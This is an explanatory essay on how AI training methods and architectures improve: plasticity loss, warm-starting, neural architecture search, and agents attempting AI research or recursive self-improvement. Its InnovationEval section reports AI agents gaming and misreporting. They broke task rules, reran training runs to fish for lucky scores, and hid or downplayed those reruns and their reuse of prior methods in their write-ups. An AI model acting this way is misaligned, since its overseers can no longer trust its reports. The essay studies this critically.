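Many neurons in these networks had become dormant, meaning they output zero for almost every input. A ReLU neuron that always outputs zero receives no gradient, so training cannot easily revive it. If each task permanently silenced one in a thousand of the remaining neurons, 14% would still be active after 2,000 tasks. The active neurons also became more alike, and the weights tended to grow.

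Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives the least-used neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, much as OpenAI's surgeries did. In the 100-object experiment, it replaced about one neuron in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. The researchers compare the method to variation and selection in evolution and conclude that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning.

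That conclusion may be too strong. In the two-object tasks, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But the network in the 100-object experiment had such a penalty and still lost plasticity, so the penalty isn't always enough.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, the reinforcement learning method behind OpenAI Five. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, even though the task stayed the same. Loss of plasticity could therefore have contributed to OpenAI Five's plateau, but nobody appears to have tested this.

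Researchers have since proposed other remedies. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that random starting weights are designed to be easy to overwrite, while a warm-started network must overwrite features it has already learned. The paper tests whether temporarily raising the effective learning rate helps. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the warm-start experiment and found that penalties on weights helped most small networks but not the larger VGG-16. Rescaling the weights worked better on VGG-16 and also beat shrink and perturb. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Such networks can learn only linear relationships, so the paper looked for ways to make ordinary networks behave more like them.

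### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

Developers could also save computation by using a small trained model as the starting point for a larger one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tried this with language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the size gave the most reliable savings. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch was at least as efficient.

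The researchers' best method shrank the old weights to 40% of their size, added new ones and then added noise to all of them. This made the enlarged model worse at first, but it consistently ended up better than one that began by reproducing the small model's behaviour. Requiring every intermediate to work therefore led to a worse final model, and natural selection cannot drop that requirement as the researchers did.

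The savings were largest with fewer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, and shrank with longer training. Developers train many production models for much longer. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Mallik and colleagues note that developers rarely grow production models this way, and the longer training may help explain why.

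### How often developers start again

Google's documents describe some models as fresh starts and others as built on earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that model was "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as built on Gemini 3 Flash, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes Gemini 3.6 Flash as built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Among Google's open models, Gemma 4 was a fresh start and the later members of its family are based on it, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

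9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google began what it called its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for the next generation of Gemini. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the dates for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon are almost 11 months apart. Updates came much faster, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), which also reports that Google discarded candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash. A failed successor does little harm when the existing model remains in use.

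Continued development can still bring large gains. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out two months after 3.5 Flash and scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, compared with 37% for 3.5 Flash. On a test of finding information in a million-token text, the score rose from 26.6% to 54.0%. One or two updates are too few to tell whether old weights slow progress in these models.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek went longer without training a new model from scratch. It released V3 in December 2024 and built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 from the same pretrained weights over the following year.

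It makes sense that developers rarely retrain from scratch, given the expense. Google DeepMind does not give a cost for Gemini 3 Pro, but DeepSeek reported in its technical report that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Pretraining took 96% of those hours, and the final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 0.2%. This final stage has since grown, and DeepSeek reported that for V3.2 it cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. A developer who replaces the pretrained weights usually has to repeat this stage too.

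The computation needed to retrain a model also rises steeply with its size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Since computation depends on the product of the two, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 100 times as much computation to train from scratch. Cheaper chips and better algorithms offset some of this increase, but retraining from scratch to remove old compromises still becomes a larger project each time.

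### What a fresh model inherits

A model trained from scratch can still pick up behaviors from earlier models, because those models help produce its training data. Google's training data for Gemini 3 Pro included AI-generated text. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an early R1-series model, a technique called distillation. It then built the released R1 from V3's pretrained weights and used V3 to grade some of the answers in R1's training data.

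OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". The word then spread to other responses, and OpenAI later found many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

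OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 started from new weights, but examples mentioning goblins in the fine-tuning data would affect a new model too. Once the researchers knew the cause, they could remove the reward and filter the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so they had to suppress the habit with a written instruction. Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, and a subtler habit could pass through several generations of models before anyone noticed it.

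Training recipes also accumulate compromises. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many details of OpenAI Five for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. For example, the system bought items according to hand-written rules, although the researchers believed the model could eventually do better without them. Rerun used the final setup, so it presumably included these choices.

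The parts of a training recipe can also depend on one another. Mallik and colleagues tuned the training settings of a small network and reused them to train wider ones from scratch. The old settings worked worse as the networks got wider. Adjusting the settings by known scaling rules largely solved this, but many choices in a recipe have no such rule. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow about a million possible recipes, and a team whose runs take two months can test only six a year if it does them one at a time. Developers therefore rely heavily on small trial runs.

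Still, a recipe is much easier to correct than a set of weights. A developer can read the recipe, change one line, and restore the old version if the new one fails.

Hardware is harder to change. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro with its own chips and software, and the model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. If a new type of network needed 30% less computation than a transformer but used existing chips only half as efficiently, training it would take 1.4 times as long, so developers would probably reject it. It might train faster than a transformer on chips designed for it, but chip makers have little reason to design them while nobody uses that type of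 network.

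## Automated search for network architectures

A network's architecture, such as the transformer, sets which operations the network performs and how they connect. Gradient descent adjusts the weights within an architecture but does not normally change the architecture itself. It relies on changing values by small amounts, such as 0.001, and this doesn't work for connections because two layers are either connected or not. Better architectures therefore have to come from another kind of search. If that search is mostly blind trial and error, the cost of complexity could return there.

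A network's layout can greatly affect its accuracy. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) tested a 15-layer image classifier with skip connections, which carry a layer's output directly to a later layer, bypassing those in between. Removing these connections raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.50% to 7.97%. Gradient descent trained both versions but did not make up for the missing connections.

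Changing a network's layout is easier in one respect than changing an organism, because gradient descent can retrain all the weights after each change to suit the new layout. When a mutation alters one of an organism's traits, its other genes can adapt only through further evolution.

### How a search works

White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, describe three parts of a search. The search space is the set of designs the program may choose from. The search strategy is the method for choosing which design to try next. The performance estimate is a prediction of how good a design is, made without fully training it.

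In the most popular kind of search space, the program designs only one or two small cells, and the network is a stack of copies of them. People decide how to stack the cells and which operations they may contain. Even so, the space used by a method called DARTS contains about 10¹⁸ possible designs. At one hour per design, 800 GPUs would need about 140 billion years to test them all.

Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning. A network called the controller generates a layout one choice at a time. The computer builds and trains that layout, measures its accuracy on images held back from training, and adjusts the controller so that choices leading to high accuracy become more likely. After 12,800 layouts, the best had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 3.65% when the researchers widened its layers. A similar network designed by humans had an error of 3.74%, and another human design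 had 3.46%. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the work used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, or at least 400,000 GPU-hours.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used evolution instead. Their program keeps a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, and changes one connection or operation in the copy. It then trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest network, even if others are less accurate. A design that scored well by luck therefore disappears unless its descendants also do well.

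They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run. Each run took 450 GPUs about a week. Evolution improved fastest, reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy by the end, and both beat random search. An enlarged version of the best evolved design then set a record accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

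Most of the computing time in a search goes to training each candidate separately. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this by treating every candidate as part of one large network. Each candidate uses the weights in its own part, so candidates that overlap share weights. The program alternates between training the shared weights and training a controller, which chooses the candidates. A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, reducing the computing time by a factor of over 1,000.

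DARTS also shares weights, and it uses gradients to choose the layout. Each connection computes a weighted mixture of all the allowed operations, and gradient descent adjusts the mixture. At the end, each connection keeps only the operation with the largest weight in its mixture. Gradients can therefore choose a layout, but only from options that people specified in advance.

Estimates that take little compute can mislead the search. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that weight sharing prevents any single design from reaching its best performance. The shared weights have to suit many designs at once, which is another form of interference. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) found that popular methods favour wide, shallow cells because they learn fastest, though they are not necessarily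 more accurate on new images once fully trained.

### The case for random search

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested whether the elaborate strategies were necessary. One alternative trained random designs briefly, kept training the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this. The other used random designs to train a set of shared weights, then used those weights to compare more random designs. Both searched the same space as DARTS with a similar amount of computation.

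The tests were image classification on CIFAR-10 and language modelling on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is hesitating between, so lower is better:

| Search method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
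| Pham and colleagues, published results | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |

DARTS did slightly better on images, but the differences were about as large as those between repeated runs. Random search with weight sharing gave a perplexity of 56.5 on a second run and averaged 2.92% error over six runs on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the perplexity of 56.3 that Pham and colleagues reported. They also found that none of 12 recent papers on architecture search provided everything needed to repeat its results exactly.

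Earlier comparisons tested only 1 to 24 random designs, which made random search look worse. Using early stopping, Li and Talwalkar tested over 300 on text and over 700 on images. With 300 random designs, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 1% of the search space, whether the space contains a million designs or 10¹⁸. If the top 1% are nearly as good as the best, a cleverer strategy can do only slightly better than random search.

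Results from NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark space of network designs, fit this explanation. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of many methods there. On CIFAR-10, random search across 500 designs reached 93.70% and regularised evolution reached 93.92%, while the best design in the space had 94.37%. DARTS reached only 54.30%, though later variants of it came within 0.01 percentage points of the best design. A standard human design scored 93.97%, more than either random search or evolution.

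The quality of the search space therefore explains much of the success. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) compared spaces by training networks sampled at random from each. The spaces used by different search methods differed significantly, which may explain some of the gains credited to better search strategies. A space built around ResNeXt, a standard human design, could match the more complicated ones made for automated search.

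They also compared samples of 100 and 1,000 designs drawn from the same design space. The best of the 1,000 beat the best of the 100 in 90% of trials, so a research team that tests more designs can report a better result even if its method is no better.

In Fisher's model, a large random change almost never helps. Random architecture search makes a change that large with every sample, yet it often finds a good design because people have filled the search space with parts that work well in many combinations. The designers use much of their foresight before the search begins, when they choose those parts.

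### Searching from basic operations

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of this human help. Each program has three functions, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. Evolution builds these functions from 65 operations, mostly from high-school mathematics, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The operations include no neural network layers or derivatives.

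Good designs are extremely rare in such a space. Even after the researchers simplified it, only about one random program in 10 million matched a standard method at fitting a linear relationship. On some easy tasks, only one in 10¹² was good enough. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

Such odds can arise when a program works only if all of its choices are right. If a random choice is right half the time, one program in 1,024 works with 10 choices, and about one in a trillion works with 40. Random search then becomes exponentially slower as designs grow more complex. Evolution can do much better if partly correct programs score higher than completely wrong ones, because it can keep each improvement and build on it.

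Real and colleagues found such stepping stones. When they searched for a single program that could learn 100 different nonlinear tasks, evolution produced a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation. Random search found no solution to nonlinear tasks. But they had limited the available operations to those that such a network uses and fixed the length of each function, so the result depended on some human guidance.

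They then removed those limits, started from empty programs, and ran 10,000 parallel processes for five days. The task was to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for an ordinary two-layer network. Its improvements, such as averaging weights over the course of training, resembled techniques people had already invented.

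Coupling also appeared in the evolved programs. Evolution sometimes set a quantity such as the learning rate to the result of an unrelated calculation that happened to give a good value on the training tasks. The value was wrong on new tasks, so the researchers had to find the line and replace it with a separate setting by hand. Deep networks were also hard to reach because the search space had no loops or function calls, so evolution would have had to discover each layer separately.

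### ASI-ARCH

Language models can search more freely because they can write new layouts as code and draw on what people already know. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that applies this approach to linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles.

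In each round, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four other good designs and notes drawn from about 100 research papers. It writes the code for a proposed change and an explanation of it. Other parts of the system check the code, train the network and analyse the result for later rounds. A design's score combines its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's rating of its quality.

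ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 designs beat the baseline, an existing linear-attention design called DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and classed 105 as state of the art, meaning the best results in their own comparison at that size. They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

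The best of the five scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average over 14 accuracy tests, and the other four scored between 0.07 and 0.75 points above it. Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

The best design gained an average of 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, but only 0.25 on the six new ones. Small differences in these averages may not mean much, since Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original.

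In training, the new designs also processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. The comparison gave every design the same amount of text rather than the same amount of computation. In the time the new designs took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might close some of the gap.

Xu and colleagues report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This is weaker evidence against diminishing returns than it seems, because the system had to beat the same designs throughout, while it could start from increasingly good designs of its own. It could therefore keep succeeding at a constant rate even if its designs were improving by less and less.

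Other evidence suggests that the search's findings generalise. The system summarised its successful designs as rules, mainly about how to route information through several paths, and applied them to three other families of network. At 340 million parameters, the average score rose by 2.05 points in one family, 0.35 in Mamba2 and 0.14 in the third. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller where human designers had already optimised the network heavily.

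### AgentNAS

ASI-ARCH relies on a language model throughout the search. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, divide the work between a language model and a conventional search program. Their system, AgentNAS, has three phases:

1. A language model proposes designs, sees how well they perform and revises its plans, for up to 160 designs. The best one becomes the seed.
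2. The model divides the seed into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. This creates a search space for that particular task.
3. A conventional program, normally regularised evolution, tests up to 160 combinations of modules.

With eight alternatives for each slot, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations. An early experiment gave each operation its own slot, which produced a space of up to 10⁹⁰. Larger modules keep closely linked operations together, so there is no need to search again for ways to combine them.

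AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying images to predicting the outcome of chess games. The seed alone beat it on 10, so most of the advantage came from the language model. Some of that advantage could have come from better training settings rather than better layouts. To check, Jeong and colleagues took the model's first design for each of six tasks and let the model change only the training settings. On CIFARTile, a task with tiled photographs, this reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, compared with 11.2% when the model could change the layout too. Changing both worked better than changing only the settings on five of the six tasks.

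The language model's designs improved quickly and then levelled off. Jeong and colleagues compared two uses of the remaining budget, which were asking the model for more proposals and switching to conventional search. Switching gave better designs for several combinations of task and model. They suggest that each of the language model's proposals is close to an independent sample, while conventional search systematically tests how modules work together.

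They also repeated the whole process ten times on each of the six tasks. The search phase significantly reduced the error on three tasks, for example from 10.3% to 9.1% on CIFARTile, but the average error rose slightly on the other three. These repeats compare the seed with the result of up to 160 further trials, so they do not show whether more proposals would have worked as well.

Within AgentNAS's search spaces, random search and evolution each did best on three of the six tasks. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of search method. On CIFARTile, random search over 160 designs reached an error of 11.3%, while random search over 1,000 designs in einspace, a much more general space, reached 69.1%. The language model therefore took over the job of designing the space, which human experts had done in earlier searches, and random search again did well once the space was good.

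The search space may also contain nothing better than the seed. For a task about fluid flow, one language model wrote alternatives that all kept the seed's central operation, and the search brought no improvement. Another model included a simpler version of that operation, which the search selected, and the result improved. Weaker language models sometimes wrote faulty alternatives or failed to produce a usable space.

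### New designs or new combinations

Most of these searches recombine known parts. For ASI-ARCH, Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas in the 105 best designs came from. It attributed 48.6% to the research literature, 44.8% to lessons from earlier experiments and 6.6% to original thinking. In the remaining designs, it attributed more to original thinking (10.4%) and less to earlier experiments (37.7%).

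The best designs mostly used established components such as gates and convolutions. ASI-ARCH discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, assuming that the network was seeing the words it was supposed to predict. This precaution is sensible, but it would also reject a real improvement of that size.

Language models may also limit the range of a search. Yoshimura and colleagues argue that the models' proposals lean towards patterns in the training data. In their system, an algorithm chooses what kind of change to make, and the language model fills in the details. They found that relying less on the model could lead to better designs. Even so, their system builds its networks from modules in existing code.

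These changes can still be non-local, since a language model can replace one kind of network with a completely different one in a single step. But the new design is usually close to something people have already published. White and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off, in which human knowledge makes a space easier to search but reduces the chance of finding something truly new.

### Use in large models

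Searches must use small networks because full-size trials cost too much. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, and at that price 1,773 experiments would cost about $10 billion. Some designs keep their advantage when enlarged, as the evolved image classifier did on ImageNet. There is less evidence that this holds for language models. ASI-ARCH's largest networks had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on only about 12 tokens per parameter, and Jeong and colleagues did not test AgentNAS on large-scale tasks.

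Some large models use the results of automated search. In 2017 Google researchers used a search to find Swish, a function that a network applies to a neuron's output. Other researchers had already proposed a version of it by hand. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 use a layer that combines this function with a gate. In 2025 Nvidia used architecture search to turn a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into a faster one with 49 billion. That search removed or simplified parts of a human design instead of creating a new one.

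OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their architectures in enough detail to tell whether the strongest models use a layout found by automated search.

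## AI agents that try to invent better training methods

ASI-ARCH used a language model to search for network layouts. The same kind of search can work on any code that a computer can score, including the code that trains a model and the code of an AI agent, a program that lets a language model use tools and act on the results. Such searches have already sped up some of the software used to train large models. It is less clear whether agents can invent training methods as good as those of human researchers, or whether improving an agent makes it better at the next round of improvement.

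### How the loop works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
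2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model writes a change to the parent's code.
3. The computer runs the changed program and scores it.
4. If the new program is promising, it goes into the database and can become a parent later.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, where the language model supplies the mutations and the scoring function measures fitness. But the mutations are not random. In one example, the parent program trained an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model proposed using six blocks and replacing the Adam training method with AdamW. The generated explanation was that a larger network could learn more complex features and that AdamW would help prevent overfitting. Both ideas were already standard among researchers. A random edit to the same code would usually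 break it.

This knowledge greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of proposals are enough, so the system can spend about 100 compute-hours testing each one. Testing 2,000 proposals would then take 200,000 compute-hours. In AutoML-Zero, about one in 10 million random programs succeeded on an easy task. At that rate, with 100 compute-hours per test, finding one success would take about a billion compute-hours.

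The quality of the proposals also matters. AlphaEvolve does better with a better language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of proposals from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones.

The score still measures the whole change at once. Suppose the extra blocks raise accuracy by 2 points and the new training method lowers it by half a point. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points overall, so the program keeps both. The score alone does not show that the new method lowered accuracy. The language model may later flag the method as a possible mistake and undo it, which a mutation cannot do.

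### Raising a fixed score

AlphaEvolve has improved parts of Google's AI development. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program for a core calculation, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also made an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, up to 32.5% faster. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's improved method for scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

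The difference between 23% and 1% comes from a bottleneck like those in the McNerney model. The figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating that time would shorten training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

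A computer can score solutions to all of these problems, but choosing how to score them can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People therefore supply much of the foresight when they design the test, as they did when they designed the search space in architecture search.

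### Inventing a method

An agent can raise a score without a new method, for example by training longer or adjusting the learning rate. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AI4AI-Bench* to separate such adjustments from changes to how a model learns. Each of its ten tasks starts from the code of an existing research project. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm and can check its ideas with a quick substitute test. The researchers then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a test the agent could not use.

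On the benchmark's scale, a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Six AI systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166, with 124 attempts scoring below the original algorithm. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The scale makes progress look smaller than it is, because a perfect score is often out of reach. In one task, a perfect score would require predicting every word of a text with certainty.

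Of the 263 submissions whose changes the researchers could classify, 141 adjusted only settings such as training time, learning rate or model capacity. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by altering the loss or the update rule. These scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems attempted such changes more often, so the changes themselves may not explain the whole gap. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that attempted such changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

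The largest gains came on a task where reinforcement learning had produced a model that solved only 17% of board puzzles. Several submissions reached 100% by calculating the best move in each position and training the model to imitate it. Switching from reinforcement learning to imitation is a large change in design, but imitation is a known method, and it works on this task only because a program can calculate the best moves. One submission used DAgger, an imitation technique published in 2011. On another task, which involved fine-tuning a model to write code, the best of 29 configurations raised the score only from 12.7% to 13.8%.

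Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, report a more direct test of invention, InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It measures whether an agent can match the gain from a recent human method it has never seen. The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which improves the reinforcement learning that developers use after pretraining.

In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, each attempt receives a single number, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, notes that many attempts also produce useful text, such as an error message. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again with this feedback, and training moves its original predictions towards the better-informed ones. If one bad line makes a 50-line program fail, training on the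 reward alone penalizes the whole program, while SDPO can direct most of the correction at that line.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The agents had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep improving the idea until they succeeded or gave up.

By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from breaking the task's rules. At similar training times, and counting only what the rules allowed, the figure was 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

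Both agents overstated these results in their write-ups. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. Their transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both also barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

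Any loop that selects methods by score would keep a useless one that had a lucky run. People would have to check the agents' claims, so automation would save less labour.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, and the change it presented as its main novelty contributed little. Neither model matched the original paper's result, and nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as thinking of it, though a test based on one human method cannot show how typical this is.

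Much research has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for GPUs. The papers' original authors graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

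The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and only one software bug needed a human fix. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Because they had started with their most ambitious ideas, they were left with their weakest ones. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

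During the work, the agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research design. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software had nearly all the same problems.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Such bias is less likely to be the whole explanation because the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting a draft. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the tool might have rejected any paper, and two research questions are a very small sample.

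OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol training another model also shows more skill at engineering than at invention. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a short prompt to carry out the training that follows pretraining. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose GPUs, start the training script and check that it was working. Jason Liu of OpenAI later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training and that Sol had adapted them to the smaller model. Luna's training method therefore came largely from people, although Liu estimated that Sol's work would have taken two researchers about two extra weeks.

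Agents have had more success when an open research question comes with a clear score. Anthropic had parallel copies of Claude look for ways to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. Each method's score was the share of the performance lost to weak supervision that it recovered. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the experiments in which agents outperformed a human comparison group.

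### Getting better at the next round

Faster progress over many rounds would require agents that improve their own ability to make improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt at this. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

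The system starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. At each step, it selects a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its performance on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The features that agents added included more precise editing tools and the ability to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

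After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The gain on the full test was probably smaller in part because choosing the best of many agents favours those that were lucky on the search tasks.

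The improvements also helped in settings that played no part in the search:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. In Orr's model, selection would have eliminated them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents improved less without the archive, but in that comparison each agent built on the latest working version, however badly it scored. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an archive is better than always building on the best agent so far.

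In another experiment, the first agent wrote all the changes, to test whether self-improvement mattered. Its descendants improved early on, but their gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents were better at making further improvements. However, the first agent was deliberately simple, with only two tools, which left plenty of room for improvement. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never changed.

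AIDE², from the company Weco, had a more demanding standard of comparison. An AI news digest from the research lab MINT quotes Weco's July 2026 announcement as claiming "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. The inner agent's solutions are graded on data it cannot see. If the grade is the highest so far, the rewritten version becomes the starting point for the next change.

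In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself, because we would expect about four of them to set a new record even if all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

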